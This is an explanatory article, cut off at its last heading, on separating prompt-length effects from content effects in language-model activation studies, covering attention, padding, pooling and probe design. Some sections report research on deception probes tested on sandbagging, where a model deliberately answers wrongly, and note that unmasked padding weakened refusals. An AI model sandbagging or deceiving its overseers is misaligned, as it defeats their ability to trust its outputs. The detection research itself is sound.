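# Separating the effects of text length and text content when comparing language models' internal states

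## Why adding text changes both length and meaning

A common way to study a large language model is to run it with and without some added text and compare its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Suppose the model first receives a question of 20 tokens (the units of text a model reads, each a word or part of one) and then the same question after a 500-token passage about a court case. The experimenter records the activations at the final token, which is the question mark both times, and finds that they differ. The difference may come from what the passage says, but it may also come from the passage's length. The second input is 26 times as long as the first, and 500 tokens of nonsense would probably have changed the activations too. Length is therefore a confounder, a factor that varies together with the one under study and could produce the same result.

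Random text can shift a model's activations considerably. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared plain prompts with few-shot prompts, which put worked examples before the question and are five to eight times as long. As a control, random text of the same length replaced the examples. On a scale where 0 means no change in direction, the random text alone shifted activations by 0.007 to 0.252 across 12 models. The largest of these shifts was in Llama 3.3 70B, where the shift from real examples was not much larger, at 0.319.

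### Activations and how researchers compare them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, often a few thousand numbers long, at each token position and updates it layer by layer. This vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer is also called the hidden state. Each layer has a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately, and an attention step, which brings in information from other positions. A passage can therefore affect the hidden state at the question's final token only through attention, apart from any vector the model adds to mark the token's position.

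An attention step contains many heads that run in parallel. In each head, the hidden state at position i yields a query vector, and the hidden state at every position j yields a key and a value. The match between query and key gives a score s(i, j), and a function named softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 0) + exp s(i, 1) + … + exp s(i, i)]

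The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position i. The sum in the denominator stops at i because attention in these models is causal, meaning it covers only the token itself and the tokens before it. If the passage had come after the question, the question's hidden states would not have changed.

Researchers usually compare two hidden states a and b using cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ovcharov's shift is 1 minus this value. Researchers also commonly use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a label, such as whether a prompt contains a threat. A probe can learn any difference that separates the labels in its training data, so if the threatening prompts happen to be longer, it can rely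 on traces of length. Both methods need a read position, which is the token, or the set of tokens averaged together, at which the experimenter records the activations.

### More tokens competing for attention

The experimenter in the example wants to measure the effect of the passage's content. But the passage's 500 tokens also compete with the other tokens for attention, increase the distance between some tokens, give the model 500 more positions to compute in, and add 500 vectors to any average or matrix statistic over the whole input.

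The competition is the easiest of these to put in numbers. Take an invented head in which one relevant token has a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. Since exp 0 is 1, each of the others adds exactly 1 to the denominator, and the relevant token's weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + number of others), with e⁵ ≈ 148.4.

With 19 other tokens, the relevant token's weight is about 0.89. With 199 it is 0.43, and with 999 it is 0.13. For the question after its passage, with 519 others, it would be 0.22. The relevant token's score is still 5 in each case. But among 1,000 tokens, 87% of the head's output is an average of the other tokens' values, whatever those tokens are.

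Real heads do not have to behave like this. Because the weight depends on the exponential of the score, a moderate rise in the score can offset a large rise in the number of competitors. To hold the weight at 0.89 with 999 competitors instead of 19, the score would have to go from 5 to about 9. Scores may also fall with distance. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) show that if a head's scores depend only on distance and fall fast enough, the denominator approaches a limit, so very distant text adds almost nothing to it. Their measurements on three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters are consistent with this. After accounting for distance, they found that a token's absolute position explained the most about a head's attention scores in the first five positions of a text, about a quarter as much in the next seven, and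 little beyond the first 25. If length effects in general follow the same pattern, which would need testing, this part of the problem is worst when one of the two prompts is very short.

Models also put much of their attention on a few tokens, called attention sinks, and above all on the first token. At one layer of Qwen-2.5-3B, Ruscio and colleagues found a head that put 0.99 of its attention on the first token, averaged over prompts and later positions. If the first token in the invented example has a score of 8, the relevant token's weight is about 0.047 among 20 tokens and 0.036 among 1,000. It loses a quarter of its weight, compared with six-sevenths without the sink. The worked figures without a sink are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

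Llama and Mistral models put a special start token before every input, and when the researchers moved this token to a later position, the sink moved with it. Qwen-2.5-3B has no automatic start token, so the sink falls on whichever token comes first. In two of its heads, the identity of that token explained 91% and 86% of the variation in the main component of the head's output later in the text. Unless a template opens both prompts with the same token, putting a passage before a question in such a model therefore changes the sink token. The activations may then differ because one prompt begins with "The" and the other with "What", which is a difference in neither length nor what people usually mean by the passage's content.

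### Longer distances, and tokens the model cannot see

How distance enters the scores depends on the model's position encoding, the device that tells it where each token stands. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes rotary position embedding as the most common choice for the standard kinds of attention. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. Write R(m) for the whole set of rotations at position m. The score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is then, up to a constant factor,

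(R(m) q) · (R(n) k) = qᵀ R(n − m) k.

The attention score depends only on the difference between the two tokens' positions, not on the positions themselves, so shifting both tokens by the same number of places leaves it unchanged. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) states this property as a theorem. For example, if a single pair of coordinates turns 0.01 radians per position, and the query and key have length 1 and point the same way before rotation, their dot product is the cosine of 0.01 times the distance. That is 0.995 at a distance of 10 tokens and 0.38 at 510. If two tokens 10 apart both shift by 500, the product is still 0.995 because the distance hasn't changed.

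Software adds padding tokens to equalise the lengths of texts in a batch, and normally masks them, which sets every attention weight on them to zero. Suppose a model's attention depends on position only through the differences between positions, and 500 masked tokens are added before the whole prompt, including its start token. Every real token's position rises by 500, so the differences between their positions stay the same. The masked tokens also add nothing to the softmax denominator. The first layer therefore computes the same attention as before and passes the same hidden states to the second, and the same holds for every later layer. The real tokens' activations stay the same, apart from rounding, even though the input is 500 tokens longer.

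Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, prove a version of this for text classifiers. The proof has three conditions that are worth checking before relying on it: positions must matter only through their differences, the mask must exclude padding from every attention and averaging step, and the state must be read at the same real token. In their tests, changing the amount of padding on the left changed none of the labels from a small Qwen3 classifier with rotary positions, but about one in five labels from classifiers they built on GPT-2. GPT-2 learned a separate vector for each absolute position and adds it to the token, so padding on the left changes the vector added to every real token. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) had already reported drastic changes in GPT-2's attention patterns, in all layers, when a sentence started at a later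 position. The rotary argument fails for models of this kind unless the software numbers the real tokens from zero.

Rounding can also matter. At full 32-bit precision, Kasa and colleagues found that changing only the number of texts in a batch moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. In bf16, a widely used 16-bit format, the same change moved one prediction by 56.7 percentage points. That was an extreme case, and it came from changing batch size rather than padding, but padding also alters the shape of the computation and therefore the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Experimenters working in 16-bit precision should measure this noise before interpreting a small difference.

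Inserting the same 500 masked tokens between an instruction and the question that follows it gives no token any new competitors. But it puts the question 500 positions farther from the instruction, which changes the scores between them. (If the software counts only real tokens when it assigns positions, the distance stays the same and nothing changes.) Masking can therefore vary distance without varying competition, which readable text inserted at the same place cannot do.

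### More room to compute, more vectors to average

Each added token brings its own hidden state at every layer. Qwen-2.5-3B has 36 layers, so it performs 720 layer-by-layer updates on a 20-token prompt and 18,720 on a 520-token prompt, and later tokens can draw on the results of all of them. Whether this extra computation is useful depends on its position. In the running example, the passage comes before the question, so causal attention prevents the model from taking the question into account at the passage's positions. Filler between the question and the read position does not have this restriction, and the model could in principle use those positions to work on the answer. Masked tokens add no useful computation, since no real token can draw on what the model computes there.

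Averages depend on text length for a purely statistical reason. If the vectors being averaged are independent and centred on zero, they partly cancel, and the length of the average vector shrinks roughly as 1/√n. From 20 tokens to 520, it would shrink by a factor of about 5. Hidden states in transformers, however, are not centred on zero. They share a large common component, and the average moves closer to it as more tokens are included. Suppose the part specific to each token has ten times the squared length of the common part and is independent from token to token, which is a simplification of real text. The averages of two unrelated texts then have a cosine similarity of about 0.67 at 20 tokens and about 0.98 at 520, so the longer texts look nearly identical. Matrix statistics such as rank also depend on text length, since 20 vectors can span at most 20 dimensions. Using only the final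 token's hidden state avoids this problem, but not the others.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) came across the effect early, in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They trained classifiers to predict which of eight length bins a sentence belonged to from its vector alone. Always guessing the most common bin gave 20% accuracy. Vectors from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that predates transformers, gave 82% to 87%. Plain averages of word vectors gave 45% to 65%, which surprised the researchers because averaging would seem to discard length. When they replaced every word with a random one, accuracy on the averages fell only slightly, so word choice was not the main cue. A better explanation was that the average vector's magnitude shrinks as sentences get longer.

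Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, repeated the exercise with six length bins and small neural networks as classifiers. They reached 66.6% accuracy from averaged word vectors and about 99% from encoders trained to reproduce their input. An untrained convolutional encoder with random weights still gave 90.3%. They therefore controlled for sentence length in their other tasks. Accuracy also depends on the layer. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) reports that, for averaged token vectors from BERT, an early transformer, accuracy in estimating sentence length fell from 0.91 at the first layer to 0.44 at the last.

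### Length has no effect apart from a filler

An experimenter cannot add 500 tokens to a text and change only its length, so the effect of length cannot be measured this way and subtracted from the total change. The table below shows why, assuming a model with rotary positions whose software counts padding when it numbers the tokens.

| Added tokens | Compete for attention? | Distances between the prompt's own tokens | Useful extra positions? | Extra vectors in an average? |
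|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, before the whole prompt | No | Unchanged | No | Not if the average skips padding |
| Masked, inside the prompt | No | Grow across the gap | No | Not if the average skips padding |
| Readable, between the start token and the question | Yes | Grow only to the start token | Yes, but without access to the question | Yes |
| Readable, between the question and the read position | Yes | Grow between the question and the read position | Yes, with access to the question | Yes |

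Filler is text or tokens added to change length while adding as little relevant meaning as possible. Masked filler tokens are free of content only because the model cannot attend to them, which also means they leave out most of what makes a long prompt different from a short one. Readable filler tokens reproduce those differences but always add some content. Random words form a very odd text, a row of full stops forms a pattern, and an encyclopaedia article has a topic. In the invented head above, 87% of the output came from the values of the supposedly irrelevant tokens, and these values differ from one filler to the next. Two fillers of equal length can therefore shift the same hidden state by different amounts, and neither amount is the true effect of length.

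A length effect can be defined as the change in a measurement when the experimenter adds a specified filler at a specified place. A content effect is the difference in the measurement between two inputs of equal length with different meanings. Ovcharov acknowledges that the random text used as a control differs from real examples in entropy, mix of tokens and syntax as well as in length. The 0.252 for Llama 3.3 70B is therefore the shift that random text produced when it replaced the examples. Ordinary prose of the same length in the same place might have produced a different shift, such as 0.15 or 0.3, and finding out would require another run of the model.

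## Stating the comparison and choosing where to read the model

Both effects depend on the filler, so a comparison that tells them apart needs three runs of the model. In the running example, the model receives the question alone, the question after the 500-token passage, and the question after 500 tokens of filler. Write h(content, length) for the activation vector that the experimenter records in a run, always at the same layer and at the same token of the question. With n for the number of added tokens, the definitions are:

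total change = h(target, n) − h(nothing added)

content effect = h(target, n) − h(filler, n)

length effect = h(filler, n) − h(nothing added)

The content effect and the length effect add up to the total change, because h(filler, n) is subtracted in one and added in the other, so it cancels. Suppose the internal state is (10, 0) for the question alone, (8, 3) after the filler and (7, 7) after the passage. The total change is (−3, 7), the content effect is (−1, 4) and the length effect is (−2, 3). If another filler gives (9, 1), the content effect becomes (−2, 6) and the length effect (−1, 1), but the sum is still (−3, 7). Since the sum is the same for any filler, it can't show whether a filler is a good choice.

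Any quantity computed linearly from the vectors adds up in the same way, including averages over many prompts and the raw score of a linear probe before it is converted to a probability. If a probe reads only the second number in the example, the total change of 7 in its score splits into 4 for content and 3 for length with the first filler, and into 6 for content and 1 for length with the other. Distances between vectors do not generally add up this way, which matters for the method of subtracting a random-text control.

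A common way to build a probe is to subtract the mean activation of one class from that of the other and use the result as a direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, point out that with paired data this subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. If one member has a 500-token passage and the other has none, their lengths differ, so the direction contains the whole length effect along with the content effect.

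A passage with no tokens has no content, so h(target, 0) doesn't exist. The three runs therefore don't form a complete grid of long and short, with and without content, and the content effect is measured only at n tokens. It could be different at 50 or 5,000 tokens. The definitions also restrict where the experimenter can read the model, because h(nothing added) exists only at tokens that occur in every run. An average over the passage's own tokens has no counterpart in the run without a passage, so it can be used to measure the content effect but not the length effect or the total change.

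### When length is part of the effect

Length is a confounder if the experimenter could have changed it without changing the thing under study, but it is part of the effect if the thing under study causes or requires that length.

Suppose a neutral instruction takes 8 tokens and a usable description of a character for the model to play takes 60. A developer who wants to know how the description affects a product needs the uncontrolled comparison, since everyone who uses the description will also add the 52 extra tokens. But 60 tokens about something else might have changed the activations as much, so a researcher who claims that the model represents the character needs the content effect. Cutting the description to 8 tokens would also equalise the lengths, but the experiment would then test a less detailed character.

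Answer length raises a different problem because the answer comes after the internal state being studied. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer and write more of it for harder questions. They used MATH, a set of mathematics problems in five difficulty levels, and recorded activations at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model had written any. A linear regression on these activations predicted the number of reasoning tokens, with correlations above 0.8 across several models. They then subtracted the mean activation for the easiest level from the mean for each of the other four. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of around 0.99, and their size grew roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning the questions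 needed. Adding the average of these vectors to the model's activations made its reasoning longer, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter.

In these models, then, much of the effect of difficulty on the activations seems tied to how long the reasoning will be. Comparing only hard and easy questions with equally long answers removes some of that effect. It also leaves an unusual sample, since a hard question with a short answer may be one that the model stopped working on before solving it, or one that appeared in its training data. Harder questions may also take more words to state, but that difference in prompt length has nothing to do with how the model handles difficulty. The same experiment may therefore need to equalise prompt length and let answer length vary.

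| Question | Comparison | Prompt length | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when someone adds this instruction? | Instruction against nothing added | Part of the effect | Part of the effect |
| What does the instruction's meaning change? | Instruction against filler | Equal | Free to vary |
| What does the filler alone change? | Filler against nothing added | The factor under study | Free to vary |
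| What does difficulty change before the answer begins? | Hard against easy questions | Equal | Part of the effect |
| What does difficulty change apart from answer length? | Hard against easy questions | Equal | Equal |

### Reading a single token

The last prompt token is a popular place to read the model because the whole prompt can influence it and the model produces its first output token from there. In a chat model, it usually belongs to the template that marks the start of the reply, so it is the same token in every run. Reading there avoids only the effects of averaging. A difference at this token is still a total change, which combines the effects of length and content, unless the experimenter has added a filler run.

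A token inside the prompt can also work if the experimenter identifies it by what it is, not by counting from the start, because the 20th token in the running example is the question mark in the short prompt but a word from the passage in the long one. Tokens before the added text can be used to test the software. Because attention is causal, their activations should be equal in all three runs, apart from rounding. If they aren't, something other than the added text has changed, such as the position numbers or the template.

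### Averaging over many tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the score of an averaging probe as

score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ),

where w is the probe's weight vector and x₁ to xₙ are the activations at the n tokens. If one token contributes 1 and the others 0, the score is 0.1 over 10 tokens and 0.01 over 100. A detector with its threshold at 0.05 would catch the short text and miss the long one, although the relevant token has the same activation in both.

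The researchers, at Google DeepMind, met this problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. One of their remedies replaces the average, which dilutes a rare signal in a long text, with the highest score among the tokens, computed separately for several learned weight vectors and then added up. In the example the highest score is 1 at any length, but noise can make the maximum depend on length too. If each token's score also contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest noise value will average about 1.5 among 10 tokens, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000, so a longer text is more likely to score highly by chance.

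Some signals are spread across many tokens. Averaging over tokens reduces noise, and if every token contributes 1, the average is 1 at any length. Pooling, the general name for combining activations from many tokens, can also recover information that no single position retains, according to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). The best rule seems to vary with the task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), reading the last token worked best for probes of the environmental theme, and taking the maximum over tokens worked best for the social and governance themes. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests both the last prompt token and the mean over the prompt, in case deeper models spread a signal across positions, and keeps the better one at each layer.

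If length differs between the classes, choosing the read-position rule by accuracy tends to favor the rule that captures the most information about length. The experimenter will then mistake its accuracy for evidence of a difference in content. It is safer to choose the read position on data where the classes have equal lengths, or to fix it in advance.

When a signal is averaged over all tokens, template tokens can make it look stronger in longer texts, even if the template is the same in every text. In the data that Bajwa and Poesio used to train a probe for high-stakes situations, template tokens made up 53% of an example, and the researchers excluded them because they diluted the average. Suppose a template adds 20 tokens with a signal of 0, and each token of the text itself has a signal of 1. The average is then 0.5 for a text of 20 tokens and 0.91 for a text of 200. The longer text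 appears to have almost twice the signal only because the template makes up a smaller share of the tokens.

A model's internal states also carry information about how many tokens it has written so far, so their average over a response can depend on the response's length. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, had models summarise sentences, saved internal vectors at each generated token, and trained a small neural network to predict from them how many tokens the model had produced so far. With the attention output of the second layer of Llama-2-7B, the network explained 95% of the variation in token count when the prompt did not mention length, and 99% when it did. If a component of the hidden state started at 1 and rose by 1 with each token, its average would be 10.5 over a response of 20 tokens and 50.5 over one of 100. Even a less regular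 drift with position would make the average depend on length. This effect is separate from the partial cancelling of vectors, which makes averages over longer responses smaller in magnitude.

### A test where the averaging rule reversed the result

An informal single-author experiment on deception probes illustrates how much this choice can matter. In earlier work, the author had trained probes on role-playing dialogues in which a character is honest or deceptive. The experiment tested these probes on responses from a sandbagging test, where a model deliberately answers some questions wrongly. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case (here, a deceptive response) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, meaning the probes tended to rank the deceptive responses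 below the honest ones.

One possible reason was format. The role-playing responses were free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses had reasoning, tags and a multiple-choice answer, and the probes averaged over all of it. To test this, the author replaced each sandbagging response with one fixed sentence that stated the selected answer, and kept the original label. The author made the comparison with two averaging rules, one over the whole response and one over its last four tokens. The author chose four tokens using exploratory data from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then froze the protocol and ran it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 912 pairs of original and replaced responses. For each averaging rule, the author trained a separate probe on 287 role-playing examples.

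| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The difference was 0.395 after the author corrected code that had split some training responses wrongly. A standard format appeared to improve the probe's transfer to new data when the probe used the whole-response average, but to worsen it when the probe used the last four tokens, so testing only one would have determined the conclusion. Neither probe worked on the fixed sentences, since both stayed below 0.5.

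The cause is still unknown. The fixed replacement sentence is far shorter than most reasoned answers, but it also has different words, drops the reasoning and always puts the answer near the end. In exploratory runs, removing only the tags made little difference, which suggests that the tags are not the whole explanation but doesn't rule out the other candidates. Each rule had a separate probe, so the difference may also come from what the two probes learned and not only from which tokens they averaged. The interval covers variation among the 912 test pairs with the probes held fixed, so it doesn't include variation from retraining them. The result may also be specific to Llama models, since in the exploratory runs on Gemma-2-9B-it, the replacement sentence hardly changed the AUROC under whole-response averaging.

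Length could explain these figures. The fixed sentence has only about ten tokens, so the last four make up a large part of it, and the two rules should give similar results. The gap between the rules is indeed smaller on the fixed sentences (0.043) than on the original responses (0.356). But two probes that both failed on the fixed sentences could have similar scores for other reasons. Testing the length explanation would require replacement responses as long as the originals and a single probe scored under both rules.

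### Identical text after different instructions

Supplying the response removes most of these difficulties. The experimenter gives the model different instructions, prefills the same response after each one, and records the activations on the response tokens. The responses then have the same length and wording, so any difference in the activations must come from the context.

Bajwa and Poesio train their deception probe this way, following an earlier design from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. A system prompt describes the assistant as either honest or deceptive, the user asks for a fact, and the reply is the beginning of a true statement. The researchers cut off the statement's last five words so that it could still end truthfully or not. In their example, both inputs have 56 tokens, and the probe reads only the 7 in the statement. It does not read the instruction, because the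 word "deceptive" could be enough to separate the classes. Their pairs for other behaviours are less closely matched. In the example for high-stakes situations, the two texts are worded differently and have 24 and 19 tokens. In the example for sycophancy, where the model agrees or disagrees with a user's false claim about a city, the replies differ only in the name of a country, which changes the length by two tokens.

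The best-known use of the design may be the "think about X" experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Researchers asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence and, while writing it, either to think or not to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". They then compared the activations on the sentence with a vector representing the word. The similarity was lower when the models were told not to think about the word than when they were told to, but it was still slightly above the level for unrelated words.

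A later replication covered 14 open-weight models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters and prefilled the sentence so that the text was certain to be the same. To get the vector for a word, the replicators asked the model to tell them about it, took the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for the other words. In every model, similarity to the word's vector was above baseline when the model was told to think about the word and close to baseline when it was told not to. The gap appeared mostly in the later half of the layers and had no clear trend with model size. In the Gemma models, a few very large components dominated the raw similarities, so the replicators first had to subtract an average activation computed on prompts without any such word.

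The instructions in this experiment differ slightly in length, because "Don't think about" has an extra word. Two of the replication's other prompt pairs help rule this out as the explanation. "There is such thing as" and "There is no such thing as" also differ by one word, but the gap between them was much smaller. A promise of reward and a threat of punishment for thinking about the word have the same number of words, but the gap was only somewhat smaller than with the direct instructions. A one-word difference in length therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for the effect.

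The design would not be safe with a larger difference in instruction length. If one instruction has 60 tokens and the other has 8, each token of the identical response can attend to 52 more tokens in one run than in the other. Prefilling controls the length of the response but not of the instructions, so the instructions still need a length-matched control.

Prefilling can also introduce a difference. A true statement may be an unlikely thing to write after an instruction to deceive, and the activations could reflect that mismatch. In another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the researchers prefilled a model's reply with a random word and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The models typically called the word an accident, so they can detect when prefilled text does not fit. One check is to compare the probability the model gives the prefilled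 text after each instruction. In the replication, Qwen and Gemma models gave a high probability to the whole sentence except its last token, whether the instruction was to think about the word or not.

### Traces of the answer's length before it begins

Even when prompts have exactly the same length, the model's hidden state at the last prompt token can carry information about the length of the coming answer. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested this on three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states of all layers at that token to predict how many tokens the model would write. Their baseline was the best single guess for each dataset, its median answer length.

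The probe had a lower average error than the baseline in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On the five natural-language datasets, its error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the probe's error was 42.3 tokens and the baseline's was 58.7. No predictor that uses only the prompt could get its error near zero here, because the model samples its answers at random. When the researchers drew ten answers to each question, the lengths typically differed from the median by 30 to 35 tokens. The same model was also tested on counting down from a given number, a task where the prompt fixes the length. There the probe's error was 5.3 tokens, against 150.2 for the baseline.

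Part of the signal reflects the prompt's own length. On GSM8K, a regression that used only question length had an error of 52.4 tokens, which was 6.3 below the baseline. The probe's error was 16.4 below the baseline, so question length accounts for about 38% of the probe's improvement. Adding the question's words to the regression raises that share to half. Making the prompts equal in length would remove at most the share due to length, and the rest of the signal would remain in the activations.

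These results exclude answers that did not finish within 1,024 tokens, which were under 1% of answers on GSM8K but 31% to 37.5% on the dataset with the longest reasoning. A probe shows only that information is available, and the model may not use it. However, pushing the activations along a related direction in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to anywhere between 155 and 283. The researchers didn't try random directions for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to this direction.

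"Explain how vaccines work" and "Name the inventor of vaccines" would probably give different activations at the last token even if they had the same number of tokens, in part because one calls for a paragraph and the other for a name. Whether this difference in expected answer length is a confounder depends on the question, as it does with difficulty. If it is, the experimenter can ask for the same form of answer to both prompts, such as a single word, though this changes the task. The answer lengths are worth recording either way, which takes no extra work if the model generates answers anyway. The "think about X" experiment has an advantage here, since the model has to write the same sentence under either instruction.

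Prefilled text in general doesn't have this advantage. Merzouk and colleagues trained another linear probe to predict, at each token of an answer, how many tokens were still to come, and it too beat the best single guess in all 20 combinations. Two identical half-finished replies can therefore have different activations because one instruction calls for five more words and the other for fifty. *LARFT* (2026) separates the planned length of an answer from the length written so far by reading at different tokens. At the first generated token, a correlation with the final length indicates planning, and this correlation emerged mainly from around layer 10. At the last generated token, the correlation indicates a record of the text so far, and it was present from layer 2. An experimenter who can read length from a response should therefore check the layer and the token position before deciding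 whether it is the planned length or the length so far.

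## Choosing the filler and checking what the model does with it

The content effect is h(target, n) − h(filler, n), so whatever the target text and the filler have in common cancels. The choice of filler therefore determines what the experiment counts as content. Suppose the experimenter replaces the 500-token passage about a court case, which comes before the question, with 500 tokens of filler. Any filler keeps the number of tokens the same, and it also keeps the question's tokens in the same positions if the software counts padding when it numbers them. The table lists what else stays the same and what changes.

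| Filler | Also holds fixed | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Masked padding tokens | Nothing | Removes the passage's meaning, its competition for attention and its positions for computation |
| Unmasked padding tokens | Number of tokens competing for attention | Removes all language; the model reads a token that its training normally hid |
| One repeated token, or a short string such as "Note:" | Number of competitors | Removes variety, grammar and topic; the next token becomes easy to predict |
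| Whitespace | Number of competitors | Same as a repeated token, and alters the prompt's layout |
| Random tokens | Number of competitors, variety of tokens | Removes grammar and topic; the next token becomes almost impossible to predict |
| The passage's own tokens, shuffled | Number of competitors, the exact tokens, much of the topic | Removes word order, grammar and what the sentences state |
| Fluent irrelevant text | Number of competitors, grammar, ordinary predictability | Replaces the topic with another one |
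| Repetition of what the prompt already says | Number of competitors, grammar | Removes new information; the model can copy where it would otherwise predict |

The right row depends on the claim. A shuffled passage still contains "judge" and "verdict", so the subtraction partly cancels the topic. Shuffled text is therefore suitable for testing whether the model represents who sued whom, but not whether it represents that the text is about a trial. Fluent irrelevant text introduces a topic of its own. If the filler is an article about volcanoes, the measured content effect partly reflects the volcano content. Averaging over many unrelated articles reduces this problem. If the parts specific to each article are independent, averaging over 20 articles shrinks them by a factor of about 4.5.

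### Padding with and without a mask

The attention mask determines whether the model can read padding tokens. Correctly masked padding before the whole prompt should change nothing in a model whose attention depends only on the distances between tokens, and Kasa and colleagues observed no label changes in 29,463 comparisons for each model of this kind. But hidden states can change without changing the label, so an experimenter who studies activations should compare the hidden states directly.

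The mask is easy to get wrong. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, a workshop paper, point out that leaving out one argument in a widely used software library makes the model treat padding as real input. To see what such an error does, they switched the mask off on purpose. They put 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 128 readable padding tokens before each prompt in ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Their measure of activation similarity is

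δ(k) = average over prompts x of [(1/L) × Σ cos(hₗ(x), hₗ(x, k))],

where the sum runs over the L layers, hₗ(x) is the activation at layer l for the plain prompt, and hₗ(x, k) is the activation with k padding tokens in front. A value of 1 means that no activation changed direction. They computed it on 128 everyday prompts.

Similarity fell clearly in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Qwen-1.8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. It fell much less in the other six models, and barely changed in the two Gemma models. The researchers suggest that later Llama versions handle padding better and that small Qwen models handle it worse. Size alone can't explain the differences, because one of the Gemma models has only 2 billion parameters.

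Averaging over layers can hide a large local change. In a model with 32 layers, if 30 layers have a similarity of 1 and two have 0.2, δ is still 0.95. The definition of δ also doesn't specify the position at which activations are read. The models whose activations drifted most are not exactly those whose output got worse. Qwen-7B's text became much worse with padding, but its drift was not among the four largest. An average similarity close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a filler had little effect on the model.

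Himelstein and colleagues also computed a refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. They did this once without padding, which gives rₗ at layer l, and once with k padding tokens before every prompt, which gives rₗ(k). The comparison is

R(k) = (1/L) × Σ cos(rₗ, rₗ(k)).

R(k) followed almost the same pattern across models as the activation similarity. This is more informative than the drift itself because both groups of prompts had the same padding. If the padding had added one fixed vector to every prompt's activation, the subtraction would have cancelled it and R(k) would have stayed at 1. R(k) changed, so the padding must have affected harmful and harmless prompts differently. Giving two groups of prompts the same length therefore does not guarantee that the difference between them is the same at every length.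 Refusals of harmful requests also weakened with enough padding.

All of this simulates a masking error, so it is not evidence against correctly masked padding, which the model cannot attend to. The same design can check one's own software. The experimenter runs the same prompts with and without 128 masked padding tokens in front and expects differences no larger than rounding error. A second run with the mask off shows whether the comparison would have caught an error. If that run also shows no difference, the test may not be sensitive enough, or the mask setting may have no effect in that software.

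### When readable padding should matter little

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) proves that even unmasked padding has only a small effect on the output of a single attention step when m·e^(−Δ) is small. Here m is the number of padding tokens, and Δ is the highest attention score of any real token minus the highest score of any padding token.

If the padding tokens together receive a share p of the attention, the new output is (1 − p) times the old output plus p times an average of the padding tokens' values. The output therefore changes by p times the difference between that average and the old output. If no value vector is longer than C, this change is at most 2pC. Each padding token contributes at most e^(−Δ) times as much to the softmax denominator as the dominant token does, so p is at most m·e^(−Δ).

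With a gap of 5, as in the invented head from earlier, one padding token can take at most 0.7% of the attention, and 128 tokens can take at most 86%. With a gap of 10, the limit is 0.6% for 128 tokens and 2.3% for 500. The limit grows in proportion to the number of tokens but shrinks exponentially as the gap widens, so it can be useless for one head and very tight for another.

The experimenter can't choose the gap, which varies between heads and prompts. A head that attends to many tokens about equally has no dominant token. The gap can also be negative, because in a model without an automatic start token, the first padding token may become the attention sink and outscore every real token. The lemma also assumes that the padding token's embedding, the vector with which it enters the first layer, is zero. Real models may not meet this condition, and some software reuses the end-of-text token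 for padding. The bound limits how far the output moves but not in which direction, so two fillers within the same bound can push a hidden state opposite ways.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of how such a result is used. The paper pads every instruction to a maximum length with zero vectors, so that instructions of different lengths become points in one space and can be treated alike in the proof. This is a reasonable step in a proof, but an experimenter who wants to rely on the same argument for a real model would have to measure the gaps for each attention head.

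### Accuracy losses with whitespace and masked filler

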